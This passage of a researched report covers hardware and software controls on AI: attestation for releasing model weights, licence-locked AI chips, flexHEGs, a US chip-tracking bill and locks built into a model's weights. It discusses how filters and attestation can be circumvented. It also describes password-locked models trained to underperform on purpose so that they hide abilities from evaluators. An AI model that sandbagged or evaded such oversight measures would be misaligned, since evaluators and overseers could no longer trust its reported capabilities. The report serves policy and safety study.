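Altering any piece changes every later value. Software can add to the measurement but cannot reset it, so a program that loads late cannot hide what loaded before it.

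The server then requests the key. The verifier, the service that decides whether to release it, replies with a random number it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement and a new public key whose matching private key exists only in the protected memory. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report from when the machine was running different software.

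The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the chip's signature and the random number, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved values. If every check passes, it encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it. The message passes through the operator's network and software, but only the protected program can open it.

### Weights that open only with the safeguards running

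*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for using this exchange with a language model. It does not report on a finished system.

In the hospital's case, the developer would encrypt the weights with a key, *D*, and then encrypt *D* with another key, *K*, which the verifier keeps. The hospital receives the encrypted weights and the encrypted *D*, but can't use either without *K*. If the developer later replaces *K*, it only has to re-encrypt the short key *D*, not the enormous file of weights.

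The approved program loads the model, refuses tasks outside the hospital's own systems, checks each user's permission and keeps the log. Suppose its measurement, shortened to four characters, is 7F3A. The hospital's server starts the program and sends its report and the encrypted *D* to the verifier. The verifier finds 7F3A on the list, decrypts *D*, encrypts it with the server's new public key and sends it back. The program can now decrypt the weights.

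Suppose an administrator then deletes the filter and restarts the server. The measurement is now C219, so the verifier doesn't release the key, and the weights remain unreadable. Editing the program while it runs doesn't work either, because the processor blocks the operator from accessing the program's memory.

When a key is divided among several authorisers, attestation lets them approve a particular program on a particular machine, so they need not trust the operator to keep the safeguards on. They still have to trust the program, because attestation confirms only that the approved filter is running, and a user may still be able to get around a poor filter with the right prompts.

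The measurement also has to cover the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wanted to keep weights and users' data secret, not to restrict what users do, so their program is a generic loader that can run many different models. A filter is often a trained model stored in its own file, so measuring only the loader would miss it. To control dangerous uses, the loader would also have to check the filter's hash and refuse to run without the correct filter.

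Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If so, withdrawing a server's approval would have no effect until the next restart, unless the program stops when its permission expires.

Attestation gives keyholders something definite to compare, which the Bybit signers lacked in practice. One method Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program file. Five authorisers could each build the program on their own computers and check whether they all get 7F3A, much as the people at a root key ceremony compare a fingerprint read aloud. Someone still has to read the source code, and it doesn't show whether the hospital should have access.

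### Who controls the key service

Anyone who can add a measurement to the approved list can approve a program that copies out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that anyone who can edit the key service's access rules can in effect decrypt the model. A quorum required only for individual requests therefore leaves a large gap if one administrator can change the list.

If the developer finds a security flaw in an approved program, it must also remove that program's measurement from the list. Otherwise, an attacker can run the old version to receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call such attacks potentially "devastating".

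Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. A cloud company's ready-made service is the most convenient, and some already support attestation. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the rules for releasing keys, and the cloud company could bypass them. If the developer runs the service on its own machines, it avoids that risk but has to build the service securely and validate attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. The service can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's security standard for the most dangerous models as effectively requiring this third option.

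That arrangement increases the risk of lockout. Some current systems give protected programs no lasting storage, so the key would exist only in the machine's memory and would be lost if the machine switched off. For the most sensitive models, the paper also suggests destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted copy is ready. A long power cut could then lock everyone out permanently, unless other protected machines also held the key.

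For models with strictly controlled access, the developer could keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This suits models that are unlocked a few times a month. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights can still store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

### What it costs to run a model this way

Nvidia sells confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin data-centre platforms, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. On Blackwell systems, it can protect up to eight chips working together and encrypt the links between them. A large model needs this because its weights don't fit on one chip.

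*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Nvidia made a similar comparison on a newer version of the chip.

| Workload | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering users, 397-billion-weight model | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| Answering users, 229-billion-weight model, four chips | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
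| The same model, eight chips | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering users, one chip, unmodified software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, eight chips | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Nvidia advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but the 14 throughput results on its page average about 96 per cent. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a firm called Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in good results. But their results broadly agree, and Asad and Grunseid also published the bad ones.

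The large slowdowns come mostly from communication, because the chip's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Each time the main processor sends the AI chip a message with work to do, the encrypted channel raises the delay from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with about 181 of these messages per output step, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the messages into one reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent.

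With a 3 per cent slowdown, a ten-second reply takes about 10.3 seconds, so confidential computing is practical, unlike homomorphic encryption. Confidential computing is faster because it computes on decrypted weights, so its security depends on the chip keeping them hidden.

Neither test examined whether the protection works. That is hard for outsiders to judge, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of public specifications and Nvidia's proprietary design.

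### Apple's version for users' data

Apple has used attestation in a consumer product since 2024. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot read users' requests. Attestation here controls access to the user's data instead of the model's weights. The device enforces this by encrypting each request only for servers that attest to running software listed in a public log.

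According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all this software in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. If a phone finds the log inconsistent, it doesn't send the data and alerts its owner, according to Apple's support page. Apple also promised to release the software itself for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant update is available if that is sooner. A version could therefore handle people's data for weeks before outsiders had examined it.

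In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved, so Google, which owns the machines, cannot substitute its own. The full set of protections was due to arrive gradually over the summer.

This is the closest thing in commercial use to the hospital example, since the operator of the hardware can't control what the approved software does. However, Apple alone approves each version. Outside researchers can inspect the software and complain, but Apple doesn't need their agreement.

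*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open alternative that serves language models on commodity hardware. Less public information is available about using this approach for weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not report that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

### The manufacturer and the supply chain

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's root keys could forge reports, and a verifier would then release the weights to an unprotected machine. The 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 schemes for dividing a key would not prevent this, because the keyholders would see a valid signature on the forged report.

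Nvidia also runs a service that compares its chips' reports with reference values. A customer who uses it depends on Nvidia for the chip, the signing key and the check. Other companies can do the check instead. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a certificate authority, is providing attestation for Google's cloud that is independent of Google's own. This reduces the customer's dependence on Google, but the report is still signed with a key that the manufacturer put in the chip.

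Apple goes further in Google's data centres. If subverting a component could leak users' data, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) list Google's Titan security chip, Intel's processors and Nvidia's AI chips as the sources of protection. They add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders could inspect it.

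Someone could also tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. For the machines it builds itself, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. Several Apple teams check the server again on arrival, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. For Google's machines, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the hardware in the system.

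Software also has a supply chain. A protected program usually includes libraries and tools from many sources, any of which could contain a flaw or planted code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the computer that builds the program a "lucrative target". An attacker who compromised it could insert malicious code that every authoriser would then approve, because the measurement would match the one they expected. Independent reproducible builds would expose this tampering, but not a malicious library that every builder downloads.

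### Choosing a verifier both sides accept

Dependence on a vendor is much harder to accept in a treaty between rival states. China would be unlikely to rely on an American company's signature as proof that the United States was keeping an agreement, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. In one of its six approaches, security features inside the chips record traces of what the chips do, for confidential analysis. The paper identifies untrusted suppliers as a severe problem. It proposes developing heavily vetted, open-source designs for measured start-up, confidential computing and tamper resistance, then persuading makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished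 chip and confirm that it matches the published design.

With such chips, a verifier that the parties had agreed on could assess the hardware for itself and decide which software to accept, instead of leaving approval to the vendor. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one state could not use the system against another.

The same tools could help domestic auditors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes outside evaluators testing a model without direct access to its weights. This would assure the developer that the weights could not leak and the evaluators that the results came from the real model.

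None of this is ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the checks built into chips until researchers make substantial progress, and that existing chips might need replacing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature.

### Machines held by the party under restraint

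In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported defeating commercial attestation on machines they could physically access. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel as those at risk. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (2025) both replied that their products were not meant to resist such physical attacks, and AMD planned no fix.

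AMD (2026) disclosed firmware flaws that a hostile operator could have exploited through software rather than physical access. A manufacturer can often fix such flaws with an update, and the verifier can then refuse machines that haven't installed it. However, an update can't stop the owner of a building from physically accessing the servers inside.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine. The hospital has little reason to attack its own server, and attestation protects the server well against careless administrators and remote intruders. A foreign intelligence service that wants the weights has a strong reason to attack its server, and has plenty of time to do so unobserved. A genuine report from that server would show that the chip was running the approved program, but not whether anyone was physically tampering with the chip.

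Apple expects that a sophisticated attacker might break into some of its servers, and it limits the damage by spreading users' requests so that nobody can steer a particular person's data to a particular machine. If one server in 10,000 were compromised, it would receive only a small fraction of the requests. This defence doesn't work for model weights, because any server that can run the whole model holds all of its weights, and one successful attack is enough to steal them.

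Ansari argues that hardware for international agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. This standard is sensible for limits on how a state uses its chips, since the other parties can respond when they find a broken seal. It is inadequate for keeping weights secret, because someone may already have stolen them by the time the broken seal is found.

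Baker and colleagues therefore want small computing centres that rival states can physically secure together. A developer can get similar protection by keeping its servers in a building it guards and offering the restricted model only as a service. Chips that stop without a licence face the same problem, because the party under restraint usually owns the chip. A developer that lets the weights into a hostile building should assume it may lose them, which would leave a lock built into the weights as the only restriction.

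## AI chips that need a licence to run

Export controls can stop a sale, but they have no effect on a chip already smuggled across the border. A licence should still restrict that chip, because the owner has to renew it every few days or weeks.

The lock relies on licences that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that its owner has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet, as Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains. A chip that needs regular licence renewals stops by itself when it doesn't receive one.

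### The licence cycle

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a deliberately minimal version. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles (the basic time steps of a processor) the chip may run.

Suppose a chip has used licences up to number 17 and its owner loads number 18, which allows 10^15 cycles. The chip checks that the licence is for that chip, that 18 is higher than any number it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then permanently records the number 18, so that the owner can't load the same file again, and starts counting down the cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, the allowance lasts just under a week. When the count reaches zero, the chip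 halts and checks for licence 19.

The chips don't need an internet connection. The owner can e-mail the regulator a list of chips and carry the licences to the data centre on a disk. Owners can also load several licences in advance, which prevents interruptions but lets them stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

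An expired licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A model's ten-second reply would then take nearly 17 minutes.

Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences but argues that it shouldn't be the chip manufacturer, which might approve questionable customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them.

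### Licensing all use or only large training runs

Petrie's 2024 design requires a licence for everything the chip does, including weather forecasts and medical imaging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could require a licence only for computations above a set size, so most owners would never have to apply for one.

This is harder to build, because one chip's workload doesn't show whether it is part of a large training run. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach that total, but 16,000 of them would take 18 days. The chips therefore have to keep a joint count of their operations.

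A simple running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 for work that took 3,000. *Part II* of the same study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by attaching a record to each result that identifies the source of every contribution.

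A limit on training also leaves gaps. Ansari notes that adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally, and that a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Someone who already has the weights of a dangerous model can use it without any further training.

A licence for all use would cover that person, but Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching for software flaws cannot detect whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them. An authoriser would have to judge the owner, as in vetted access, and then license the whole machine for any use.

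### A firmware update for existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to chips it has already sold. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older versions, and have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has all three features.

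On that basis, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, that a more robust version would take six, and that deployment would be possible within a year. A version built into the hardware would take two to four years. These are rough guesses about a design that had not been built, and Petrie gave no cost estimate.

Protected memory may limit how often a chip can renew its licence. Petrie guesses that chips have tens or hundreds of unused protected bits, and each licence would permanently use up at least one. With 100 bits, a chip that had to last five years would need licences that last about 18 days. A regulator who discovered a problem the day after a renewal might then have to wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop.

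Nvidia introduced a restriction of this kind in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler, because the cards had to detect mining, whereas a licence treats all work alike. But Nvidia accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit on one model. A licence has a similar weakness, since a chip accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed unless a later update blocks that version.

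Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips, which might persuade a cloud company but not a smuggler. Someone with a well-equipped laboratory could perhaps defeat the check on a single chip, but Petrie expects that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive.

The firmware version could still be a useful first step, because its licences and approval process would carry over to stronger hardware.

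### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across thousands of small security blocks among the circuits that do the chip's calculations. Each block controls something minor but necessary, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number and returns the signature, which the block checks before it increases its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the computation, which ruins the chip's results.

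As with attestation, the random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 37 trillion numbers. The chance that a new number would match any of them would be about one in 10^25.

The intruder here has to get past all 10,000 blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them, whereas an intruder into a computer system usually needs only one success. Someone who could do this with 99.9 per cent reliability for each block would have about a one in 22,000 chance of succeeding with all of them.

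That calculation assumes the blocks fail independently, but a single mistake in a shared design could open them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs that use different kinds of cryptography, including some that a quantum computer could not break.

A stolen signing key would also unlock every block that accepts it. The matching public key is permanently built into the circuit so that nobody can substitute another, but this also means the authoriser cannot replace it after a theft. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

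The blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block needs about 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. Ansari thinks each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

Lockout is a more serious concern. If the authoriser lost every copy of its signing key, the chips would stop permanently. If the connection to the authoriser failed, they would stop when their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which would leave time to carry new licence files to the chips by hand.

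Some data centres keep their machines offline to prevent leaks, and their operators may object to the random numbers leaving the chip. Petrie estimates that each licence renewal would send out about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes.

The paper reports no prototype and gives no budget estimate. It says only that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

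### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, control the use of an AI chip through a separate guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. The chip and the processor are inside a sealed enclosure. If sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

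The guarantee processor follows the rules in its firmware. It could require a licence for every computation or only for large ones, or let a model run only with certain safeguards. To keep the rules current, it could also block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. The owner, a government or a group of governments could control changes to the rules. With a group, an update takes effect only if at least *k* of the governments sign it.

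A flexHEG device could also fall back to a basic set of rules when its licence expired. It might, for instance, let the owner keep using a few chips together but not connect them into a large cluster. Such a fallback would make lockout less harmful. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous fallback would weaken the control, and that nobody could repair a flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the owners' cooperation.

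Some of the parts exist. One prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell cryptographic devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under a US government security standard. Engineers would have to adapt these enclosures for AI chips, which give off a lot of heat. It is unclear how well the enclosures would resist an attack by a government laboratory, and researchers have broken an older IBM device.

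Petrie and Aarne propose spending $10 million to $100 million on four projects: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable record of what the chips compute, and software that checks this record against the rules. Their staffing estimates total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results.

If the finished system fitted easily into existing servers, deployment could take two to four years. The most promising place for it is the card that connects a server to the network, because a manufacturer other than the chipmaker can supply it. If chipmakers had to build the system into their products, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. A chipmaker that began in January 2027 would reach that point between late 2030 and late 2034, but Petrie and Aarne's goal was large-scale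 deployment by 2027. AI programming tools may speed up the software development, but they can't make companies replace their chips sooner.

David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEGs, originally wanted them to enforce agreed rules without any authority knowing who owned the devices or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and inspectors would need to visit the devices until long experience showed that the seals could be trusted. Those visits would require a register of owners and locations.

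### Which parts still need research

In ratings from April 2026, Ansari labels a mechanism "near-term" if it needs only engineering, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks using existing commercial security features | Near-term | Resistance to an attacker who has the chip |
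| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | A working, tamper-resistant counter |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | Years of design and manufacturing |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Strong physical security |
| Training runs that several parties must sign | Speculative | A prototype and rules for managing keys |

The H100 already counts its own operations to help programmers find problems. Adapting those counters would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner because firmware can access them.

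Petrie's estimate of six months for the firmware licence is compatible with these ratings. A version built quickly might stop a company from casually using smuggled chips, while a treaty would need protection against a government with its own chip laboratory. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and then another four years for them to become widespread enough.

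### Signatures from several governments

Anyone who can refuse a licence has power over the chip's owner, and a government could use that power in an unrelated dispute. Several proposals therefore divide the authority to sign licences.

In the strictest version, a large training run starts only after every party to an agreement has signed its approval. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union made such an agreement, and a company wanted to train a model above the agreed size. The company would submit the same description of the run to all three, and its chips would check for all three signatures before starting, so any party could block the run by refusing to sign.

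Nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists several unanswered questions, including how to choose the signatories and what happens if one doesn't reply. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a rival's run without giving a reason. If it counts as consent, someone who wants the run approved may only need to stop a refusal from arriving. Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring only a majority, which prevents any one government from vetoing a run but lets the others overrule it.

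A licence signed only at the start can't stop a training run that becomes dangerous later. Meta trained its Llama 3 model for 54 days, for example. If the chips had needed a new licence every week, the signatories would have had seven more chances to stop the run.

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggests that industrial AI chips should run only if three major international bodies all give signed permission each week. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became an immediate danger.

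In Buterin's proposal, the same three signatures would work on every chip, so the signatories could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. Buterin argues that this would make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The scheme would also leave consumer computers unaffected and cause developers little trouble until the signatories used it to stop the chips.

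Buterin's proposal treats every chip alike, so a regulator could not stop a smuggler's chips without also stopping a hospital's. It is a way to pause AI development and could not be used to control access to one dangerous capability. Petrie's licences name individual chips, so a regulator can stop the smuggler without affecting the hospital.

The rule is also very vulnerable to lockout, because a single missing signature would halt industrial AI chips everywhere. Limiting accidental shutdowns to about one every ten years would require each body to miss its weekly deadline no more than about once every 30 years. The bodies could sign a month in advance (ICANN signs even further ahead for the internet's root zone), but a deliberate pause could then take a month to begin.

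Buterin would turn to licensed chips only if he thought legal liability for harm from AI was not enough. He calls both measures temporary, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what requires a supercomputer today. Governments could also leave the system by making chips without the lock, a problem Petrie and colleagues acknowledge with flexHEGs.

### Nvidia's objection

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied the allegation, and in August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects built-in controls altogether.

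Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous. The company accepts optional software that users control, such as a feature for finding a lost phone, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

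The argument is strongest against a system with a single authoriser. Hackers who stole the licence-signing key could use it to keep unauthorised chips running, but not to shut chips down, because the designs described here have no shutdown command. To turn chips off, they would have to prevent renewals until the existing licences ran out, for example by disabling the authoriser's computers. Dividing the key among several parties makes it harder to steal, but if every party must sign, an attacker can block renewals by disrupting any one of them.

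Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access creates vulnerabilities. But the flaw Blaze found in the chip only let users escape the government's control. This is better evidence that owners will get around a chip licence than that hackers will exploit one to shut down hospitals.

Clipper is a closer commercial parallel, since foreign customers might also avoid AI chips that contain a government control. The H20 dispute suggests that suspicion alone can cause trouble, because buyers can't easily confirm that a proprietary chip has no hidden switch. The flexHEG proposal calls for open designs and independent inspection of finished chips to address this. Ansari still expects many countries to reject remote shutdown as a threat to their sovereignty and rates the idea politically speculative.

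### The Chip Security Act

Much of the argument in Washington concerns the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters say it deals with a chip's location and does not require a kill switch.

Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the commerce secretary a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism for verifying whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists on-site inspections, company statements and signals from the chip among the options.

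A chip's response time can reveal its approximate location because no signal travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends the chip a message and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Ansari rates a software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimate that the several dozen servers it needs would cost less than $1 million over several years.

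Location checks could still become part of a licence. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", which disables a chip that can't prove where it is. The committee's requirement is only to detect diversion, so Congress or a regulator would have to go further to make chips stop working. But that would be easier if chips could already prove their location, so opponents have reason to be concerned.

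The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is a supporter of the bill, though it is consistent with the low cost estimate for software checks.

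Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill as too weak. The commerce secretary could choose inspections instead of location signals, and the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced. A company that knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

By late 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence act on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for their version. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China,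 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The group presumably includes the Chip Security Act, but negotiators had not yet published the defence act's final text, which Rehman expected in December.

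## Locks built into a model's weights

A simple chip licence covers everything the chip runs, so it can't block one dangerous skill while keeping a hospital's model running. A lock built into the model's weights could block just that skill, on any chip.

The usual safeguards are training a model to refuse some requests and having the service that runs it check questions and answers with separate filters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that both methods restrict a model's output without removing the underlying capability. Anyone who gets past them can use it in full, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

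A developer could instead train a separate model for each class of user, leaving virology papers out of one model's training data and security research out of another's. Users can extract little about a subject from a model that wasn't trained on it. But each version needs its own training run, so five versions cost about five times as much as one. Covering every combination of ten locked subjects would take 1,024 versions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several models out of one set of weights.

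### Passwords in the prompt

An early method put a password in the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, without the password, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers that a model with 1 billion gave to programming problems.

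Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to hide a known ability in a model, so that they could test whether evaluators' methods would find it. They found that further training could restore most of what the password hid. The ability stayed intact in the weights, and the password affected only when the model used it. Other researchers have tried passwords as real locks.

### A key that rearranges the weights

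*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which are unlocked by a list of weights to swap instead of a password in the prompt. Anyone can download the file and run it unchanged as the public model. An authorised user first swaps the listed weights, and the same numbers in their new order form a more capable model.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and neurons, which process each word separately. The key swaps heads and neurons between layers. For example, swapping a neuron in layer 2 with one in layer 7 changes where each gets its inputs and sends its results. In the experiments, the swaps involve about 5 per cent of the weights.

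Doing this to a finished model ruins it, as El Feghali and colleagues confirmed on a model with 8 billion weights. Both arrangements therefore have to be used from the start of training, which has two stages.

In the first stage, joint pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary public text in both arrangements. Errors in the keyed arrangement update all the weights, while errors in the public arrangement update only the 95 per cent that the key doesn't move. Because its errors can't change the movable weights, the public model learns to rely on those weights as little as possible.

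In the second stage, private fine-tuning, the developer freezes the 95 per cent and trains the movable weights on the restricted material, using the keyed arrangement. Those weights are also present in the public model, in other positions, so changing them could alter its behaviour. To limit this, training minimises

*L* = *L*ₚ + *β*·*D*

where *L*ₚ is the keyed model's error on the restricted material and *D* measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted since pretraining. The constant *β*, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the price of drift. A change that cuts the private error by 0.05 and adds 0.2 to the drift lowers the total by 0.03, so training favours it. If the same change added 0.6 to the drift, the total would rise.

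El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. Models this small have no dangerous skills to lock, so the team used harmless skills instead.

| Locked ability | Weights in model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million | Steady improvement | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Wins over 85% of comparisons | Wins about 15% |
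| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalls every one | Recalls none |

Another AI model judged the comparisons in the instruction test. The biographies gave each imaginary person an age, job, hobby and salary, and the keyed model had to fill in the missing detail exactly.

Training both arrangements at every step doubles the computation. In separate runs with the smaller model, training the keyed arrangement only on every twentieth step reduced the extra computation to about 5 per cent, with little loss of quality. The public model also needed about 6 per cent more steps to match an ordinary one, so the total extra computation is probably closer to 11 per cent, which is still far less than training a second model would require.

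El Feghali and colleagues used the biographies to test the lock. An attacker without the key who retrained the public model on half of the biographies recovered none of the others. An attacker with as much as 90 per cent of the key recovered almost nothing. Fine-tuning left statistical traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves, but not how it rearranges them. There is no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure, and El Feghali and colleagues say it still needs testing against stronger attacks.

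The biographies are also an easy case for the lock, because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help in guessing another's. Skills are more connected than these facts, and Greenblatt and colleagues restored password-locked programming ability with very few examples. El Feghali and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test on Spanish or instruction following.

The design can have more than two levels. A 180-million-weight model with three keys learned German at the first level, Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third, with almost no change in the public model. Each level includes everything below it, as with security clearances. This is awkward when users need different capabilities. If cybersecurity were at the first level and virology at the second, a virology laboratory would also get the cybersecurity capabilities.

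### A dial on every component

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes a way to give each user a different mixture of restrictions. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and controls how much of each component a user's requests may use.

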